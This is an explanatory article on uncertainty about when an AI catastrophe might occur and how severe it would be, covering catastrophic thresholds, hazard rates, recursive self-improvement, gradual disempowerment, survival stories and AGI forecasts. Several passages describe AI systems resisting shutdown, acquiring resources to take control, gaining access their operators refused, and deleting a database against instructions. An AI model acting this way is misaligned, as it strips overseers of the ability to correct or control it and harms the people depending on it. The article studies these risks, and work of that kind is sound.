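# Timing and severity uncertainty in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

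## What does it mean to be uncertain about the timing and severity of an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. Researchers describe several ways one could happen. A terrorist might use an AI model to build a biological weapon. A system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. Competing companies might put unreliable systems in charge of power grids or hospitals, or institutions might hand so many decisions to machines that people could no longer take them back. No AI disaster of this size has happened yet, so researchers cannot calculate a frequency from past cases. Estimates rest heavily on theoretical arguments and expert judgement, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. The people who make them are unsure when such a disaster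 might happen (timing uncertainty) and how much harm it would do (severity uncertainty).

Uncertainty about timing and severity breaks down into four unknowns. The first is whether there is a catastrophic threshold, a level of AI capability or of society's dependence on AI beyond which a catastrophe becomes much more likely or irreversible. Danger might instead grow gradually. The second is where the threshold lies, if there is one. The third is severity, or how much humanity would lose, and the fourth is reversibility, or whether the survivors could repair the damage. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion question from a Singapore conference on AI, has a similar list, noting that opinions differ on the severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability of AI's harms.

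In public debate, people often reduce uncertainty about timing and severity to a single number, usually called p(doom). It is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause one of the worst possible outcomes. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker, and there is no standard method for calculating the figure.

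Suppose that Ana and Ben each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. Ana is certain that a threshold exists and that AI will cross it within five years. She gives a one-in-ten chance that an engineered pandemic follows and kills several hundred million people, after which the survivors rebuild within two generations. Ben gives only a one-in-five chance that a threshold exists. If it does, he expects the world to cross it in about fifty years, and he gives even odds of an outcome in which nobody dies but humans permanently lose their say over the future. Ana's estimate is 1 × 0.1 and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.5, so both come to 10%, although they disagree about whether a threshold exists, when it would be crossed, how likely a catastrophe would then be, and what form it would take. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same point about economic models, in which scenarios with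 an identical p(doom) are not equivalent because they differ in growth and social welfare.

Severity and reversibility affect how much safety work to do, meaning research, engineering and policy that aim to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The position of the threshold affects when to do it, since Ana has five years and Ben has fifty. All four unknowns affect how fast to develop AI. Governments have to choose before they know the answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

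### The scale of outcomes

In *Existential Risks*, an early attempt to classify severity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would fare), with probability as a further dimension. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

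Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely in severity. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced models, a risk is catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so the figure is a legislative choice rather than a natural break in the harm. Researchers tend to set a much higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. The two uses of the word differ by a factor of tens of thousands in the number of victims, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little until the speaker has chosen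 between them.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two reasons not to define the term simply as extinction. That definition is too broad, because humanity will die out eventually in any case and only premature extinction is a catastrophe in the relevant sense. It also excludes cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently.

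People dispute whether loss of control to AI would be a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) uses a separate premise to claim that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he grants that one can question it. The dispute is partly about whose future counts. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Someone who accepts that will judge some AI takeovers less severe than someone who does not, even if both expect the same events.

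| Outcome | What people lose | Can they recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty disaster | Dozens to millions of lives, or billions of dollars | Yes |
| Recoverable collapse | Much of government, industry and technology, perhaps for centuries | Yes |
| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to rebuild, though some humans survive | No |
| Permanent loss of human control | Any real influence over civilisation's direction, possibly without a single death | No |
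| Extinction | Everyone | No |

The last three rows describe existential catastrophes, as usually defined. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that the endpoints can overlap and need not follow in any order, and that a death toll is a poor guide to whether the harm is permanent. Large, healthy populations might remain powerless forever, while the survivors of a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people might still be able to recover.

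Writers on AI do not always distinguish severity from reversibility. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They plotted those 12 by severity and persistence, and defined three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes harm that is easy to contain and falls below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes grave damage but can be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and total. They classed eight of the scenarios as bounded and four, all of them extinctions, as strict.

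The exercise shows how much of the literature concerns disasters short of extinction, but it cannot show how severity and permanence relate, because both axes used the same cost estimate and so had to rise together. Persistence also meant the difficulty of halting a harm in progress, not of repairing it afterwards. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their chart does not cover Ben's scenario of a takeover without deaths.

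Official definitions differ on the same point. Stix and colleagues compare two of them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. On a literal reading, a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions would meet the European definition but not the report's, because the system's users easily regained control.

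Reversibility would also be the hardest unknown to settle, even after the event. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world that looks permanent. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe but could not be certain, since the regime might still fall. As one remedy, she considers defining "existential catastrophe" by the loss of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) instead of by what eventually happens. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

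Their accounting shows how the pieces fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability of avoiding every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Ana's P(C) is 10%. She is sure that the survivors would rebuild, so her Q is 1 and her existential risk is zero. If she came to think that one such pandemic in ten would end in permanent collapse, her Q would fall to 0.9 and her existential risk would rise to 1%. Ben's first term is zero and his second is 10%, because humans in his scenario lose control without any acute disaster. An analyst who dropped the second term would report Ben's existential risk as zero.

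### Capability, society and the calendar

A "threshold" can mean a point in AI capability or in society's condition. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to design a new pathogen or carry out AI research without human help. A societal threshold is defined by how many vital services depend on AI systems, what those systems are permitted to do, and whether people keep the skill and authority to take over. A calendar date marks when, on someone's assumptions, the world reaches one of these thresholds.

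Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that society enters when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals other than the intended ones, or a malfunction. A model that is harmless in a sealed laboratory could be dangerous if it controlled a power grid, so predicting when society will be vulnerable requires assumptions about where people will deploy the system, what they will let it access and how well their safeguards will hold, as well as what it will be able to do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even fairly limited systems can create hard control problems if they are widespread enough or connected to important decisions.

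In their safety policies, AI companies use a similar term, "capability threshold", for a level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Each company sets this level by its own judgement, and the catastrophic threshold might be well above it or below it. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on how advanced those abilities would need to be.

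Estimating a date from a capability requires two more assumptions, about how much capability is enough and how fast capability grows. For example, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and estimates when uplift will reach the level that corresponds to the automation of coding. The update sets that level at 20, while the group's full model uses 32 in its median case. The update also considers doubling times of about 3.5 months and 5 months for uplift minus one, the quantity it extrapolates. For the same current capability, using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by about three and a half months at the slower pace, and using 5 months instead of 3.5 lengthens the whole remaining wait by more than 40%.

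Even if we knew when a threshold would be crossed, we would not know when a disaster would occur. Stix and colleagues allow for a "suspended" loss of control, in which society is already vulnerable but the trigger has not yet come or the safeguards are still holding. Most published forecasts are about something earlier still, the arrival of some level of AI. One such level is transformative AI, which changes civilisation as a whole, for example because it can take control or doubles the rate of scientific progress.

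### Probability distributions and hazard rates

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when a stated level of AI might arrive. The probabilities across all possible dates add up to 100%. People commonly summarize the distribution in four ways. The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. The mean is the average date, weighted by probability. An 80% interval usually leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

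The mode, median and mean coincide in a symmetrical distribution with one peak, but beliefs about when AI will arrive are often lopsided, because the arrival can come only a little sooner than expected but may come much later. Suppose a person's timeline follows a lognormal distribution, a standard curve with a long right-hand tail, with a median m of 10 years from now and a spread σ of 0.8. Its mode is m·e^(−σ²), or about 5 years, its mean is m·e^(σ²/2), or about 14 years, and its 80% interval runs from about 3.6 to 28 years. This person could truthfully answer "five years", "ten years" or "fourteen years" when a journalist asks for a date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that major newspapers exaggerated how far the forecasters' views had moved by comparing their old modes with their new medians.

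The possibility that the event never happens also makes timing forecasts harder to summarize. Someone who gives "never" a probability of 20% can still have a median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, but the mean is infinite and the 80% interval has no upper end. Some forecasters avoid this by giving a date conditional on the event happening, which will be earlier than an unconditional one.

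Where a distribution spreads belief over dates, a hazard rate measures danger at a given moment. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the hazard is a constant 1% a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The chance of getting through the year is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, which leaves

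1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11%. The correction is small over one year and large over ten. The cumulative hazard then reaches 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the true figure is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%.

A hazard can change over time. A hazard of 0.5% a month for six months and 1.5% a month for the next six also adds up to 0.12, and so gives the same 11% for the year, although the danger is three times as high in the second half. State risk builds up with time, but step risk comes with each advance in capability, however fast developers make it, so the sum for step risk is over advances instead of months.

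Finally, a person may be unsure what the hazard is. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that no threshold exists and the hazard is zero, or that the world has already crossed one and the hazard is 2% a month. The average is again 1% a month, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is again about 11%. After a year without a catastrophe, someone who was sure the hazard was 1% would not change their estimate. The unsure person would lower their probability that the hazard is 2% only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

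## Is there a catastrophic threshold, or does danger grow by degrees?

People who agree that the danger from AI will rise can still disagree about whether it will rise suddenly or steadily. Suppose the hazard of a catastrophe is 0.01% a month today and will be 1% a month in twenty years. It could stay at 0.01% for ten years and then jump to 1% when AI crosses a threshold, or it could climb in a straight line. The cumulative hazard over twenty years is about 1.21 in both cases, which gives a 70% probability of catastrophe by the end. In the first ten years, however, the probability is about 1% with the threshold and about 27% with the steady climb. A threshold would therefore leave a decade of near safety in which to prepare, but a steady climb would require reducing the danger at once.

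### The case for a threshold

The usual argument for a threshold starts from the claim that AI could become able to take control from humans. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this claim to two ideas in Bostrom's work: the orthogonality thesis, that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A system that wanted only to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that AI might not need to be smarter than humans to take control, because millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough.

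The argument for a catastrophic threshold assumes that AI systems will pursue long-term goals, that developers will fail to make those goals safe, and that people will give the systems enough access to use their abilities to gain power. Under these assumptions, the threshold is the point after which an AI rebellion against humanity would succeed rather than fail.

The next claim is that AI will speed up AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Such a feedback loop could carry AI past the takeover threshold before anyone had time to react. This would happen only if AI made research easier at a faster rate than research became harder.

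The last claim is that humans could not regain control. Kasirzadeh describes how a system that acquired computing power would become more capable, and so better at acquiring more, while outsiders became less able to intervene. In nature, something usually limits such growth, as when predators run out of prey. The argument assumes that no rival AI, government or surviving institution would limit it here.

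Some of these claims could be true without the others. Without the feedback loop, there might still be a threshold, but the world would approach it more slowly and probably with more warning. If humans could regain control, crossing the threshold would be a recoverable disaster.

### Does the research loop sustain itself?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that a feedback loop of self-improvement will quickly make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim about growth needs strong evidence, and that the evidence is against it. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow stage can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually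 stop any growth. Exponential increases in computing power have also tended to produce much slower improvement in what computers can do.

A defender of the loop can reply that AI supplies the extra researchers. Whether it supplies enough is a question about quantities, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what one would have to measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. They also raise the capability of AI systems, C, which then help with research. Progress accelerates by itself, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, if

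ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

Here Ȧ is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. If the left-hand side is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero over time. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. The model therefore has a sharp threshold at 1, even though every quantity in it changes smoothly.

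To estimate which side of the boundary AI is on, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors, which must be at least 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be tripling each year, so the return is 1. The second is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The third is the gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index, which must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop does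 not yet sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Ho (2026) in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If only that input changes, the required gain falls to about 7%, and 9% is more than enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the required gain would be about 32%. The 9% is just as uncertain, since it depends on self-reported productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast with AI, and Anthropic gives a figure of about 4 for its own staff.

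An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably be better at some parts of research than others. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also slow the loop.

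AI progress could accelerate in narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, without accelerating in the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check and slowly at everything else. That would weaken the link between AI speeding up its own research and an AI takeover, which would presumably require broad abilities. But some dangerous skills, including parts of hacking, are also easy to check, so they might improve quickly too.

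*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model in which the loop also has a critical point, but that point need not coincide with any particular level of capability. Whether the loop passes it depends on how strongly improvements feed back into research compared with how quickly further research becomes harder, so two equally capable AI systems could be on opposite sides of it. Sharing improvements between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is, and increasing difficulty can later end the process. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a feedback loop does not by itself imply any law of growth. Good was too confident when he wrote "unquestionably", but the 2026 estimates are much too rough to rule out a self-sustaining loop in the next few years.

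### Danger that accumulates

Kasirzadeh calls the takeover story the "decisive" hypothesis, because a single abrupt event settles humanity's fate when one superintelligent system affects every part of society at once. Her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, is that many ordinary AI systems cause smaller, local disruptions, which spread along particular connections and combine. These gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

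Her main illustration is set in 2040. For years, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into larger networks, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. A healthier society might have recovered within a month or so, but in this one, already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and countries absorbed in their own crises cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

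Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario has a societal threshold, although accumulative risk is often taken to mean that there is no threshold. Society drifts towards it gradually, then collapses suddenly. A company could therefore test every new model, find none of them able to take control, and still be contributing to a catastrophe.

The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her example supports the claim that shocks now spread globally, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered from most of that disruption. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity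 is a reason to build monitoring, though she accepts that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that society was close to a critical point.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could develop gradually, without a final shock. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on humans. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less influence when they vote, strike or refuse to buy things. These effects reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Humanity could end up permanently powerless even if no AI system ever rebelled and each step looked sensible to whoever took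 it.

This argument assumes that AI will become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, and that competition will disadvantage those who keep humans in charge. The usual reply is that AI systems that did what their users wanted would warn them about this loss of control and help them prevent it. People could also keep ownership of the machines, which would give them an income and a say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that obedient systems are enough. Each person may use AI to compete with everyone else, and anyone who declines only falls behind. The reply is strongest if people can coordinate before they lose their bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment may therefore also have a point of no return, although it might go unnoticed at the time.

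Companies have so far reported little sign of such a slide. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their answers suggest that AI has not yet displaced human labour on a large scale, but they concern past effects and modest expectations, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage in which AI can do almost everything.

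### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no catastrophic threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which each happen at their own speed. Before a new capability changes an industry, companies must train workers and reorganise, and governments must settle what the law allows.

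Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to thresholds in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people at most tasks. They argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would neither arrive with an unmistakable event nor immediately affect world politics. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. People can decide how much power to hand over at any level of capability, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humans could no longer stay in control. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. For the remaining dangers, they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

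The main reply is that a catastrophe could happen before AI spreads through the economy. A feedback loop would run inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own tools very quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests. A terrorist needs access to only one model. Slow diffusion makes mass unemployment next year unlikely, but it offers much less protection against either of these dangers. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it makes the threshold depend on human behaviour, and critics doubt that competing companies and armies will keep withholding power from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, that it might cause some discontinuities, and that early warning systems for it are important.

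*AI as Normal Technology* is meant as an account of the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic threshold could agree with the paper about the median. Much of the dispute is about outcomes other than the median.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) covers much of the same ground as an earlier reply by the writer Scott Alexander, and its author suspects that the "normal technology" essay remains popular because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it does not show that the essay is wrong. The more sceptical *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares some writing about AGI to alchemists' hopes for the philosopher's stone, because it expects AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*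 responds to a more limited challenge from a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far. He argues that its dangers do not, because new abilities emerge unexpectedly in many fields, and that this justifies restrictions on what companies may release. The essay defends resilience against him, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. If they remain reluctant, society will be more fragile than the "normal technology" view requires.

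### The ways in which no catastrophe comes

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive. They start with the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, which leaves four main "survival stories".

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main objection |
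|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Money, talent and the record of progress suggest that AI will keep improving, and human-level systems in large numbers may be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | People disagree about the danger, and those who develop AI gain a great deal while everyone shares the risk |
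| Alignment | Powerful systems have no wish to destroy humanity | Even indifferent systems would compete with humans for resources and resist their control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, and small risks add up |

"Destroy" here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their personal lives.

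Each of the four stories is a layer of protection, and destruction requires all four to fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With a 90% chance for each layer it is 1 in 10,000, and with a 10% chance it is about 66%. Moderate disagreements about each story therefore produce enormous disagreements about the probability of destruction. The method is useful for locating a disagreement, but its result is no more reliable than the four guesses behind it.

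In discussing cultural plateau, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that accidents might persuade governments to act, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. Small accidents are likely but might change nothing, and an accident big enough to force a permanent ban is much less likely. Cars and air pollution kill millions without leading to bans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also mention "points of no return". The more deeply people build AI into their work and private lives, the harder it becomes to stop developing it. This is another threshold that society could approach gradually.

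Alignment faces a problem even if developers build a harmless system. If a very intelligent AI were indifferent to humans and left Earth to explore space, its makers would build another that was more useful to them. Oversight has a similar weakness, since having a safe system encourages developers to make a more powerful one.

Their case against oversight depends heavily on considering a period of a few thousand years. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the probability of destruction is about 95% over 3,000 years but only about 1% over ten. The long period makes oversight look hopeless, but it is a poor guide to the coming decades. This part of their argument also does not need a sharp threshold, because over such a long period a small, steady hazard is sufficient once AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity.

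### A vague boundary can still be useful

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planning around reaching AGI can make sense even if experts cannot agree on what it is. He imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. As they climb, a faint haze thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. They cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud or, later, when they left it. Yet at some point they were clearly inside it, and they were right to bring ropes. The idea of "being in the cloud" was most useful when they were planning their route from below, and least useful at the misty edge.

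Ord compares developing AGI to climbing through a cloud, with superintelligence as the clear air above. He thinks the climb has already become "a bit misty", and notes that a February 2026 *Nature* article argued that existing systems qualify as AGI. For planning, he prefers the concept of transformative AI, because its arrival is likely to disrupt plans that would mature later.

The analogy with hikers in mist shows that a vague date can still be a good reason to prepare, which answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody will be able to say when AGI has arrived. It doesn't answer their other objection, that nothing sudden will happen, because the danger beyond a vague boundary may rise steeply or gently. Hikers can also turn back when the mist becomes too thick, but losing control of AI may be irreversible. If it is, a society that waits until everyone agrees it has entered the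 dangerous region may have waited too long.

### What would favour a threshold over a slide?

AI companies already have some of the evidence that would distinguish the two pictures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A sharp threshold would become more plausible if the gain in research productivity rose well above the required level and stayed there as the easy improvements ran out, and more plausible still if the gain extended to work whose results are hard to check. Bursts of progress that stall at the next bottleneck would make a threshold less plausible. Rapid progress alone would do little to settle the question, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for rapid progress without self-amplification.

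Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view predicts that companies will keep meaningful supervision of AI systems as capability grows. Widespread removal of human approval from important decisions would be evidence against this view. A system that gained access its operators had refused would be stronger evidence, because its capability would have given it power without anyone's permission. The view needs tests like these. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* considers the charge that the worldview is "almost tautological", and a view that fits every observation cannot help anyone decide whether danger has a threshold or grows by degrees.

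Signs of an accumulative catastrophe would appear in how society recovers from smaller failures. If each cyberattack or market crash involving AI spread to more sectors and took longer to repair than the last, resilience would be falling even if no single system was especially dangerous. Signs of gradual disempowerment would include governments drawing less of their revenue from human work and organisations losing the ability to reverse AI decisions because nobody there knew how to do the job.

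A long period without disaster would be weak evidence about whether there is a threshold. In the example of the two hazard curves, the chance of ten quiet years is about 99% if there is a threshold at the end of them and about 73% if the danger climbs steadily. Ten quiet years would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the threshold by only about 1.3, even though the hazard would be about to jump a hundredfold if the threshold exists.

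## How far away do forecasters think it is?

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the next century. Most predict when AI will reach some level of ability, not when it will reach the catastrophic threshold. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters choose different levels of ability and partly because they disagree about how quickly AI is improving.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

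The simplest method is to extend a trend. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, where length is how long a human professional would take. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. If that pace continued, agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s. At the faster recent pace, they could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. The method is based on real measurements, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also does not establish how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as AGI.

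Structured models also estimate how much computing power AGI would require. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have computing power comparable to the human brain's, and her median for AGI was around 2050. Analysts who later put newer trends into such models got central dates around 2030. Critics can dispute each of a model's assumptions separately, which is harder with a bare opinion. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them shift the forecast by decades.

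The AI Futures Project's model avoids the brain and asks when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate. The time remaining is then

T = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)],

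where U₀ is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, uses median values of 2, 20 and 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026, which is the spring of 2028. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 4, and starting from there would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay it to the spring of 2030. Forecasters therefore cannot narrow the date to within two and a half years without knowing how useful AI is to programmers today.

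The group also ran versions of the model based on METR's task lengths and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the inputs each time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

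The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. In results from November 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Such panels show how expert opinion varies and how it responds to events, but AI experts may not be good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Earlier forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though the evidence for this comes from a small dataset.

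Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of many people and score them for accuracy. Metaculus users react quickly to news, and the platform has a good record on short-term questions with clear answers, but that record doesn't guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event in the 2030s. A platform can score a question about AGI only if the question specifies a verifiable test, and such tests are usually narrower and easier to pass than what people mean by AGI. This probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

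Few firms would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they thought was fifty years away, so investment by technology companies may also reflect a forecast. But the companies that invest most make some of the boldest predictions themselves, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. They may also invest because they fear what would happen if a competitor got there first.

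### Current forecasts and their milestones

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
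| Metaculus, early 2026 | The platform's own test for AGI | Median about 2033 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

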